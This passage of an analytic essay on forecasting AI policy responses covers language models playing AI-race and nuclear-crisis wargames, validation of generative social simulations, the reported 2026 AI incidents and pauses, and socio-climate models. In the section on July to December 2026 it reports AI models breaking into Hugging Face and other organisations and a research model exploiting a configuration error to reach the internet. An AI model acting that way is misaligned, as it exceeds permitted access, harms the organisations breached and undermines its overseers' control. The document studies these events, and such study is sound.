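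That difference would matter to anyone using the simulation to forecast the effects of a policy. Suppose one company copies its rival's last choice, while another chooses unsafe development at random 55 per cent of the time. If the copier's rival has been unsafe in 55 per cent of rounds, the two companies have the same average. If the health minister then persuades the rival to develop AI safely after the hospital incident, the copier becomes safe too, but the other company stays unsafe 55 per cent of the time. A forecaster who had matched only the averages could not tell the minister which result to expect.

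The predictive weights call for some caution. For people, the statistical model's balanced accuracy was only 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50, so 48 per cent is a large share of a weak prediction. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every low-risk decision and almost never at high risk. Because it was playing against a copy of itself, its rival's choice revealed the risk level. The rival's 43 per cent share therefore gives the misleading impression that Claude Opus 5 responded strongly to its rival.

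The models' play was also less varied than people's. An algorithm that groups similar sequences found 11 patterns of play, and people used all of them. Three patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was again the exception, with 52 per cent of its sequences fitting no pattern. Some of the gap comes from the design, since there were 340 people but only 60 sequences from each model, and people faced different opponents while the models faced copies of themselves. Those differences are unlikely to explain why play was so heavily concentrated in a few patterns.

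Other experiments support this finding. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, had nine models play a repeated cooperation game that people had already played on the same networks. They studied the model that came closest to the human average. On one network, it cooperated 29 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent, but the model's players differed less from one another, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17 for people. The model also responded differently to its neighbours' choices than people did. More capable models may not match human variation any better, because, according to the literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models become more deterministic in such games as they become more capable.

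Researchers can give each player a personality to add variety, but the models may follow the label too closely. When Pham and colleagues changed a player's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, its share of unsafe choices rose by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured appetite for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. Similarly, if a language model is told to play a hawkish national leader in a crisis wargame, its hawkish choices may simply reflect the prompt.

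Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. As the number of players grew, GPT-5-nano's share of unsafe choices rose from 16 to 27 per cent and then fell to 22, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 83 and 87 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues' model generally predicts more danger with more competitors, but these results don't test that prediction because the payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed with the number of players.

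### A race that never speeds up

The companies in Fernández Domingos and Han's game choose how fast to develop AI, but their speed does not affect when the race ends. In nine rounds, two unsafe companies complete 13.5 steps each and two safe ones complete nine each, but the chance of the race stopping after each round is the same for both pairs. An earlier version of the game, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), ends when a company completes a set number of steps. In that version, an unsafe company moving at 1.5 times the normal speed would finish a nine-step race in six rounds.

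In both versions, an unsafe step is the same size in the last round as in the first. The AI Futures Model instead assumes that better AI helps a company improve its AI faster, so a small lead could become a large one. In the experiment, a company that falls half a step behind can catch up with one unsafe choice. If the leader's steps kept growing, that company might never catch up, and the pressure to be unsafe in the first round would be much greater.

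The game therefore fixes the technology more completely than Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the companies' speeds determine when AI gets ahead of safety research. An analyst could replace the fixed step with a range of growth rates and recalculate the equilibria in seconds. She would still need new players to find out how people respond, because those in the existing experiment could always catch up.

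## Language models in the place of national leaders

The companies in the race game had two possible moves and a known prize. National leaders in a crisis have many more moves, and there is no agreed way to score the result, so researchers who build a crisis wargame for language models have to invent much of the game themselves.

### How such a wargame works

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a game in which two language models lead rival nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta. Each model receives a role prompt and a scenario text that describes what is at stake. President Alpha is young, cautious and afraid of looking weak, while Premier Beta is unpredictable and takes large risks. Every turn, each model also receives a description of the current state (for example, that it has 39 per cent of the two sides' conventional power and 57 per cent of their nuclear power) and a list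 of what its opponent announced and did in the last five turns.

The model first assesses the situation, then forecasts its opponent's next move, then announces an intention and chooses an action. The action can differ from the announced intention, so a player can bluff. Both sides choose at the same time from 30 moves, which range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. A computer program then shifts territory, reduces each side's forces, and sometimes makes a nuclear-level move more extreme than the player chose, to simulate an accident. The game ends when one side has gained enough territory or time runs out.

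Moves chosen from a fixed list are easy to score, but players can do only what the designer thought of. If players can propose any move, a referee has to decide what happens next, which takes a human a long time. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, reports that a few of the college's seminars have used language models to speed up this work.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when language models both play and referee, they determine what each side attempts and what counts as having happened. If one player orders a cyberattack on a power grid and the model referee rules that it killed 300 hospital patients, the other side's retaliation depends on a death toll that nobody calculated. Matlin argues that such wargames should not inform policy unless their users can show, in a form others can audit, that relying on them is safe.

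Forecasters are interested in these games mainly because they are quick to repeat. League and Dawson wrote in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that researchers can run hundreds of games in hours instead of dozens over months. A randomised version of RAND's Cyber Surprise would need about 80 groups of people, but language models could probably finish it in a day. Researchers can also change one fact and run the game again with the same models, which retain nothing from the first game.

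Running more games measures the model's behaviour more precisely, but doesn't make it more like a government's. Suppose real governments would strike first in 40 per cent of crises of some kind, but a model playing them does so in 60 per cent. Ten games would give an estimate of about 60 per cent, plus or minus 30 points, a range that includes the governments' 40 per cent. A thousand games would narrow the range to between 57 and 63 per cent, which excludes it. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who weighs a steak with his thumb on the scale and gets the same wrong weight every time.

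### Experts and models in the same crisis

To measure that bias, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave language models the same game as 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the game, the teams advised the US president during a crisis near Taiwan, where small Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

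Each team made two moves. It first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. It then learned that the president had used the weapon, which had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and had to respond again.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game. In each run, one model wrote a discussion among six imaginary experts, then stated what they had decided. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 games for each version of the set-up and compared how often the human experts and the models chose each of 21 possible actions.

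GPT-4o, the most capable model, matched the experts least often. It did not differ significantly from them on nine of the actions, compared with ten for GPT-4 and 16 for GPT-3.5. These matches are uncertain, because a comparison of 48 teams with 80 games would usually miss a real difference as large as 50 against 60 per cent.

The experts' and models' decisions mostly depended on the same facts. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate. China's intentions changed the decisions of the experts and of all three models. The weapon's accuracy had no significant effect on any of them, and the crew's training affected only GPT-3.5. As in the race game, this kind of similarity is more useful to a forecaster than matching averages. But the test was fairly easy, because two of the three facts had no significant effect on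 the experts' decisions.

The models also differed consistently from the experts. All three were more likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon do the targeting. After the misfire, all three were more likely to increase defence production. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalation.

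Payne's summary that the study found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts is too strong. With a longer simulated discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it.

The discussions were poor. The imaginary experts made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to argue, and Lamparth and colleagues call the result a "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's decisions. The models in the race game, by contrast, overreacted to a change of personality. Perhaps newer models follow such descriptions more closely, or perhaps any model does when it plays one character instead of writing a whole meeting.

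The three models were in use in 2024 and are now several generations old. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce better discussions, but no newer test against expert players seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The closest study, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), simulates a dispute over Greenland and compares eight models' moves with how governments behaved in superpowers' territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. Those governments faced different crises with different options, so even close agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between models and experts playing the same game.

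### Nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, with 329 turns in total. In 20 of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military targets. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused it twice by making GPT-5.2's moves more extreme. Eight of the 30 available moves were concessions, and no model ever chose one.

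Even allowing for sampling error, 20 games out of 21 imply an underlying rate of at least about 76 per cent. The bigger problem is that this is the rate for these models in this game, and the game rewards escalation. Each turn, the side that chooses the more extreme move gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and territory decides who wins. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities counts for much less unless somebody has already used a nuclear weapon, so a player that noticed this would have a reason to use a small one first.

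The scenario texts also discourage concessions. In one, allies will desert a leader who backs down. Another tells the player that its opponent may launch within hours and that success requires decisive nuclear action. In a third, the leader faces imprisonment or execution, and the text advises that "all options must be considered". Most of the texts describe backing down as a disaster, which makes it less surprising that no model made a concession. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) similarly argues that the scenarios were too extreme to extrapolate to the real world.

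Payne replies to part of this criticism by arguing that the setting did not dictate the models' play, since all three received the same Cold War setting and behaved very differently. The difference in behavior shows that the models matter too, but not how much the setting raised escalation for all of them.

Payne also considers why governments have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, when the models in his games used them readily. Models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. Alternatively, real leaders may never have faced enough pressure to break the taboo, which may be weaker than it looks. The second explanation is worth taking seriously, but forecasters can't use the games to choose between the two because no humans played in them.

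### Training data or game design

League and Dawson expected to see similar escalation in their own wargame between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the language-model players set their own goals. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

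Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that models have learned to escalate because their training data includes strategists' writing on nuclear war, which covers coercion and deterrence much more than how to calm a crisis. League and Dawson propose instead that models escalate because of the goals that a game gives them.

Payne's results give each side some support. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, which suggests that design matters. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenario texts, including the two most alarming ones. The models' own tendencies seem to matter too. In games without a deadline, under the same rules, the most extreme move in a typical game was about 850 for Claude and 175 for GPT-5.2, on a scale that puts the first nuclear strike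 at 450.

An older experiment is also evidence against a fixed tendency of language models to use nuclear weapons. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) found some form of escalation in all five models they tested, but only rare nuclear use. Those models chose from 27 listed moves over 14 simulated days, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), so a list of moves alone does not lead to near-universal nuclear use.

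League and Dawson admit that their runs can't decide the matter. They ran each version only a few times. If they ran the first version three times, for example, a model that used nuclear weapons in 63 per cent of such games would still have about a 5 per cent chance of not using them in any of the three. They also made two changes to Payne's design at once, leaving out the goals and allowing free moves, and they don't know which change mattered.

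A larger experiment could separate the effects of the two changes. It could test four models with and without a goal, and with listed or free moves, for a total of 16 combinations. Running 50 games of each would give 800 games. Comparing the 400 games that have a goal with the 400 that don't would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. At the speed League and Dawson describe, the 800 games would take days.

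Even that experiment would not test the training-data explanation. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different texts, for instance giving one many more accounts of crises that ended peacefully, and have them play the same game. Both explanations may be true. An instruction to win on one's own terms may lead to nuclear use because the texts in which states pursue such goals are mostly about coercion.

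A game's design can also make escalation nearly useless as evidence of a model's tendencies. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the model advises the only nuclear power in a board game and makes one decision, after nine rounds that the researchers scripted. Launching is always the best move because it eliminates the opponent and ends the game, so a model may launch because it is warlike or just because it understands the rules.

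These wargames vary technology more than RAND's Day After games do. Lamparth and colleagues varied the accuracy of an AI weapon, and League and Dawson added new weapons between versions of their game. Neither change made the players more aggressive, although the evidence is weak because there were only a few runs. But the technology stays the same once play begins. No leader has to make decisions while an AI system becomes more capable every week, which is the situation forecasters of takeoff most want to understand.

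Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour that leads to war. League and Dawson accept this for games played only by models, but expect people working with AI to make more of the real decisions. If the health minister in the hospital case asks a language model for advice, a forecaster needs to know the model's tendency to recommend a halt and estimate how often the minister takes its advice.

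### Plausible players and real ones

The same problem affects the whole field of generative social simulation, in which language models stand in for voters, consumers or officials. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed the field in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2026), which first appeared as *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). According to *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), the researchers in 15 of the 35 studies reviewed relied only on their own judgment that the simulated people behaved believably, and did not compare them with real people.

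Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may make simulations harder to validate. In an older simulation, such as Schelling's model of segregation, a critic can read the rule that each household follows and object to it. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out that in simulations that use language models, the rule is hidden in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The critic can only change the prompt and see how the output changes, and even that is unreliable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed a model's decisions.

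Le and colleagues ran a stricter test. They collected 1,233 laws, regulations and similar measures, many of them about AI, and asked models to predict whether each would pass, which of 34 kinds of organisation it would affect, and whether it would help or harm them. They scored the predictions on cases that people had checked against public records. To stop models from learning the answers, they trained them on measures from before 2024 and tested them on later ones. A model's original training data may still have included information about a test case, much as one of Green's volunteers might have recognised a disguised conflict.

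They also tested whether giving each organisation its own language-model player, and letting the players negotiate, improved predictions of who would gain or lose. This did not beat the best alternative, a model trained further on the public record, though the comparison is not quite fair because the simulated players did not have the extra training. Green's human role-players, by contrast, did much better than people who only thought about a conflict. A forecaster should not assume that role-play works for language models just because it works for people. Unlike two students, who bring different minds to a negotiation, two copies of one model may share the same mistakes.

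### Does more accuracy help?

Chen worries that users look to such simulations for answers instead of using them to explore a problem, as Bankes advised, and argues that better models will not solve the problem of trust. People who want an answer judge a simulation by whether it predicts correctly, which nobody can check in advance for a new policy. If ten runs end differently, they conclude that the tool is unreliable, while a user exploring the problem would ask why the results differed.

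Chen argues that even a much more reliable simulation would discourage exploration if people used it in this way. Her evidence is indirect. It comes from a study by Stadler and colleagues in which people who put questions to a language model reasoned less deeply, even when its answers were accurate. She adds that language models are poor at suggesting unusual futures because they tend to produce the most likely text.

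The best evidence on whether accuracy builds trust comes from work with emergency planners. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), Li, Das and Shirado worked with a university's emergency team for about 16 months. The team knew about older crowd simulations but had never used them, because it doubted they captured enough detail about the university. The researchers and the team built a simulation of a graduation ceremony in which 13,000 language-model players moved around, exchanged messages and responded to emergencies.

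The planners began to trust the simulation only when they could check the parts they cared about against reality. Errors in early versions were useful because they prompted the planners to explain details of people's roles and relationships that they had never written down. The team eventually used the simulation to train volunteers, revise evacuation procedures and plan infrastructure, but did not treat it as a forecast. The simulation changed their plans, but this doesn't show that an evacuation would now go better.

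This counts against the strongest reading of Chen's argument, because accuracy that they could check persuaded the planners to explore. It also supports part of her case, since they came to use the simulation in much the way she recommends. But researchers helped them for more than a year, and a minister using a chatbot alone may not get that far.

Exploration also needs accuracy, but mainly about the differences between scenarios. Suppose a real minister would order a halt 70 per cent of the time if the rival company also stopped, and 20 per cent of the time if it did not. One simulation gives 45 per cent in both cases, and another gives 95 and 45. Both are wrong by 25 points in each case, but the second correctly shows that the rival's decision changes the chance of a halt by 50 points. Even a careful user of the first would wrongly conclude that the rival's decision doesn't matter. Similarly,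 someone who used the models of 2024 to explore the effect of a leader's personality would have wrongly concluded that pacifists and sociopaths make the same decisions.

More accuracy therefore helps if someone can measure it. A university holds a graduation ceremony every year and writes a report afterwards, so its planners can compare a simulated crowd with a real one. Governments have no such record of AI takeoffs, so Chen's pessimism is closer to the truth for them. A simulated minister who behaves realistically in a dispute over chip exports may still behave unrealistically when AI research is speeding up every month.

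Researchers could test the rest of Chen's argument by giving officials the same simulation of the hospital case, half of them through a chat window and half through a table that compares many runs. If the officials with the table more often noticed that the minister's decision depended on the rival company, the form of the interaction would matter as Chen expects. Repeating the test with a less accurate model would show whether the form of the interaction or the model's accuracy matters more.

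## The 2026 pauses as a test of policy-response forecasts

Since July 2026, forecasters have had their first series of serious AI incidents followed by real decisions from AI companies and governments. Storytellers, game organisers and modellers had described such decisions in advance, so forecasters can compare those expectations with what happened.

### July to December 2026

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic said that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins by their own models (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

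The Russian magazine Profile reported in *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* that OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models used.

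On 20 September OpenAI found that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and it paused training again. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. OpenAI's most advanced models now train without the live internet and practise on stored copies of web pages. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

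In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety." *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time. Amodei argued that only a law could make every company comply. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people.

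The American government chose to rely on companies' promises. At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January.

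The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the US government calls the subject "super intelligence". According to the American treasury secretary, when Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the two agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

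These dates give a first, rough observation of *D*, the time a government needs to act. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. By 3 December, more than 19 weeks after the announcement, there still seems to be no binding federal limit on AI training. The companies delayed themselves by weeks, but *P*, the delay that government action adds to AI progress, has so far been close to zero, because the reported terms of the accord concern auditors and committees and don't require anyone to stop training.

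None of this shows how long a government would take to respond to an incident that killed people. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the two countries would probably report incidents such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The channel would help the health minister in the hospital case only if both governments had already taken these steps.

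### What forecasters had said

The comparison should use only forecasts made before June 2026. For games, the relevant date is when people played them. Players who made their choices in 2025 could not have known about Hugging Face, even if the organisers reported on the game in late 2026. By then, however, the organisers could have known which choices had come to look important.

*AI 2027* came closest to describing a company that has to decide whether to pause. Kokotajlo and colleagues treated a slowdown as a real possibility but did not commit to it, writing one ending in which the fictional OpenBrain races on and another in which it slows down. They placed the decision in 2027 and made evidence of deception by the AI the cause. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI stopped after its agents reached systems they were not supposed to, and Anthropic delayed training though no incident had prompted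 it.

The story's earlier chapters match events less closely. In early 2026 OpenBrain's security staff are "mostly blocked" from adopting policies that could slow research. In August the real OpenAI halted training and accepted expensive monitoring, and Anthropic later moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work. In mid-2026 the story has China begin to nationalise its AI research, while the real Chinese government was about to agree to talks with Washington. Any agreement later in the story would come too late to count as a forecast of these talks.

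The AI Futures Model included no forecast of pauses, accords or talks, so it can't be scored on them. In August, its forecasters made their dates conditional on nobody slowing AI on purpose, and strictly speaking, the companies have now broken that condition. But a six-week delay matters little to a forecast whose plausible dates span several years, so readers can still compare the dates with events for now.

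The organisers of the same group's tabletop exercise expect no major government intervention before somebody automates research engineering. Events so far fit this forecast, but it's unclear when the organisers first made it, so it can't count as a clear success.

RAND's Robot Insurgency game best matched the US–China talks. Once players learned that rogue AI agents had caused the attack, all four groups said that cooperation with China was vital. This was in effect a conditional forecast, and the condition held in July, when OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion. But the players were reacting to 26 deaths in the game. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the preparatory talks as part of consultations on trade and the economy, so the two governments may have agreed to discuss AI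 mainly because they were already negotiating about other things.

The players considered shutting down dangerous machines and isolating data centres, which are much stronger measures than a voluntary accord. Nobody played an AI company, so the game could not produce a pause by a company.

Race models mostly suggest that companies would not pause, since they explain why companies cut corners. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team chooses its level of safety once, so an incident cannot change that choice. The model allows for partial caution, and there are signs of that at Anthropic. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors.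 Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the pauses better, because its companies hold back when they think the risk of disaster is high. But it too dates from 2026 and may not have preceded the incidents.

The table compares the forecasts with the three responses. "Not asked" means that the source made no prediction on the point.

| Source | Made or played | Published | Company pauses | Voluntary instead of binding action | US–China talks |
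|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | By April 2025 | April 2025 | Possible, in 2027 | Partly, OpenBrain merely reassures the government | No, China begins a national AI effort in mid-2026 |
| AI Futures Model forecasts | December 2025 and April 2026 | Same months | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI Futures exercise | Over 30 runs, dates unclear | Date unclear | No single answer | Partly, no major intervention expected this early | No single answer |
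| Robot Insurgency | By 2025 | 2025 | Not asked | No, players considered shutdowns | Yes, once they knew the cause |
| RAND's loss-of-control games | June 2025 to February 2026 | 2026 | Choices not reported | Choices not reported | Choices not reported |
| Intelligence Rising | By 2024 | 2024 | No, races recurred | Not asked | Called cooperation crucial but did not predict it |
| Race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | 2013 | 2013 | No | Not asked | Not asked |

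No source predicted all three responses. Combining the pause from *AI 2027*, the weak government from the AI Futures exercise and the talks from Robot Insurgency would have made a good forecast, but nobody did this in May 2026, when there was no way to know which parts to keep.

### Why the test is weak

The incidents happened within months of one another and involved many of the same companies and officials, so they count as roughly one case. If one model had given company pauses an 80 per cent chance and another 40 per cent, a reader who had trusted them equally should now put about two thirds of her trust in the first. She should not discard the second, because pauses would still happen two times in five if its forecast were correct.

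A larger group of forecasters is also more likely to include someone who is right by luck. If four people each guessed at random on three yes-or-no questions, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them got all three right.

The questions were chosen in hindsight. Company pauses, voluntary accords and talks with China are in the table because they happened. A list written in May might have included questions about whether the government would take over an AI company, prosecute an executive or ban a model, and a forecaster who correctly expected none of these gets no credit. Forecasters also face no penalty for failing to predict something that nobody thought to ask about, such as training AI on a stored copy of the internet.

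Vague wording makes it easier to mark a forecast as correct. It is unclear, for example, whether a 14-day wait before using a new model is a pause. OpenAI's August pause would count under most definitions, although the company kept training on a smaller scale. Anthropic's delay might not count if "pause" means stopping work already under way. The voluntary accord may also change. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force, which would make the players who favoured compulsory measures look better and the AI Futures Project somewhat worse.

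Someone without any model could have correctly predicted that companies would stop briefly, that the government would ask for promises and that diplomats would agree to meet again. A method's partial success in 2026 is therefore a poor reason to trust it until it outperforms such simple forecasts on a new set of incidents.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

The comparison is harder still if the decision-makers had read the forecasts, because a forecast can change what it predicts. A warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, and a prediction that a rival will race may persuade a government to race first. Sarma and colleagues list this effect, called reflexivity, among the limitations of current forecasting methods.

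Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI disaster has a 50 per cent chance if nobody pauses and a 10 per cent chance if companies do. A forecaster publishes a probability of disaster *q*, and companies believe her enough to pause with probability *q*. The true chance of disaster is then

0.5(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.5 − 0.4q.

If she publishes 50 per cent, the chance of disaster falls to 30 per cent and her forecast looks too high. Her forecast is accurate only if *q* equals 0.5 − 0.4*q*, which gives about 36 per cent. But if she publishes 36 per cent, fewer companies pause and disaster is more likely than if she had published 50 per cent. A forecaster who wants to be accurate should therefore publish a different number from one who wants to prevent the disaster.

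The AI Futures Model avoids part of this problem because it forecasts what would happen without a pause. A pause therefore cannot refute the forecast, even if the forecast caused the pause. The problem remains if companies read an early date and invest more to reach the predicted milestone first.

*AI 2040*'s Plan A is an open attempt to use reflexivity. Its writers put the chance of the plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) and published it to make such a deal more likely. The interview in which Kokotajlo discussed the plan took place in late July, after the Hugging Face attack, so it doesn't belong in the table. Plan A also requires a verified agreement to ban runaway AI research, which is far more than a dialogue and an incident channel.

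### Who had read the story or played the games

There is some evidence that the forecasts reached powerful people. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people, including Vice President Vance, read *AI 2027*. AI company researchers, congressional staffers and serving officials have also played in the AI Futures exercise or RAND's games.

That establishes an audience but not influence. None of these accounts identifies a player who later decided to pause training or negotiated with China. OpenAI attributed its September pause to the research model that had gained internet access, and Amodei attributed Anthropic's delay to a higher standard of safety. Either company might have done the same without *AI 2027*. The story may also have made leaders quicker to recognise a dangerous situation, but showing this would require records of the decisions or a candid account from someone who was present.

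*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might react to a catastrophe. They expected it to be a large cyberattack, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Their planners assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the November elections, would quickly try to shut down AI but would struggle, partly because so much of the economy depends on building data centres. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

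These rehearsals could also change the outcomes they predict. Curi writes that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and that executives want to shape the policies leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe. If a company expects Congress to order a shutdown and lobbies against one in advance, the lobbying may make its forecast wrong.

Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months, or roughly between April and October 2027. The companies could give an outside body sealed records of what their players expected Congress, the White House and rival companies to do. If the event happened, that body could score the predictions against what each actually did.

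## Putting decisions inside generated futures

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by putting actors into every run of a scenario generator and letting them respond to what happens in that run. Climate researchers have taken this idea further than anyone studying AI. They had a similar problem. *Charting pathways to climate change mitigation in a coupled socio-climate model* points out that climate models generally take the future path of greenhouse gas emissions as given, but that path depends on what people decide.

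### A climate model with politics in it

The best-known attempt is *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, which Frances Moore, a climate economist at the University of California, Davis, and her colleagues published in Nature in 2022. *How to model society’s response to climate change* (Moore, 2022) describes the model's six linked components. Three track public opinion on climate policy, the share of people who behave in climate-friendly ways, and how people interpret the weather they experience. A policy component turns opinion into measures such as a carbon tax. An emissions component calculates how far emissions fall below a path with no climate policy, and a simple climate component converts emissions into temperature. The temperature changes the weather, which can change opinion, and the cycle repeats until 2100.

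The team found the links between components through a four-day workshop and a search of research in psychology, law, political science and engineering. Moore counts eight feedbacks, but the table includes only the seven listed in *New study offers a glimmer of hope for climate solutions success* (dana1981, 2022). The last column gives possible counterparts for AI, which are not part of Moore's work.

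| Feedback | In the climate model | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Social conformity | People copy neighbours who support climate policy or install solar panels | People pick up their colleagues' views on AI |
| Perception | Extreme weather raises support for action, unless people get used to it or see it through party loyalty | An incident such as the hospital outage raises support for a halt |
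| Political interest | A policy strengthens the industries that gain from it and provokes those that lose | Growing AI companies spend more on lobbying |
| Credible example | Advocates who cut their own emissions persuade more people | A company that has paused its own training argues for a law |
| Force of law | A new law changes what people consider normal | Licensing makes unlicensed training look reckless |
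| Falling costs | Wider use makes clean technology cheaper | Better AI speeds up AI research |
| Warming and emissions | Warming affects the economy and energy use, which slightly lowers emissions | AI raises output, which pays for more AI |

Engineers have plenty of data on how quickly clean technology gets cheaper, but nobody has comparable data on how much a new law shifts public opinion. Moore's team therefore gave such feedbacks a wide range of possible strengths and used past events to narrow it.

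In Roberts's interview *Fran Moore on how to represent social change in climate models*, Moore explains how her team checked its model against real data. The team started part of the model in about 2010, drew many combinations of parameters, and ran each one forward for about ten years. It then compared the results with the average carbon price and with answers to a repeated Pew survey question in about nine countries. Combinations that came closer to the real record counted for more in the final runs. As a second check, the team used a study of how Swedish carbon prices had affected emissions.

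Moore calls these calibrations limited. The carbon price leaves out most climate policy, including fuel standards and rules on renewable electricity. Support and prices both rose slowly over the ten years, so the data also provide little evidence about what happens when a feedback takes off. She claims only that the model seems to be "not going completely crazy" over this short period.

### Five groups of futures

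The team ran the model 100,000 times and grouped runs in which policy and emissions followed similar paths. The approximate shares and temperatures below come from Moore and dana1981.

| Group | Share of runs | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48% | 2.3°C |
| Aggressive action | Over a quarter | Below 2°C |
| Technical challenges | Almost a fifth | About 3°C |
| Delayed recognition, and little and late | About 5% together | 3–3.5°C |

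With no climate policy at all, the model gives 3.9°C. More than 90 per cent of the runs end between 1.8 and 3.0°C.

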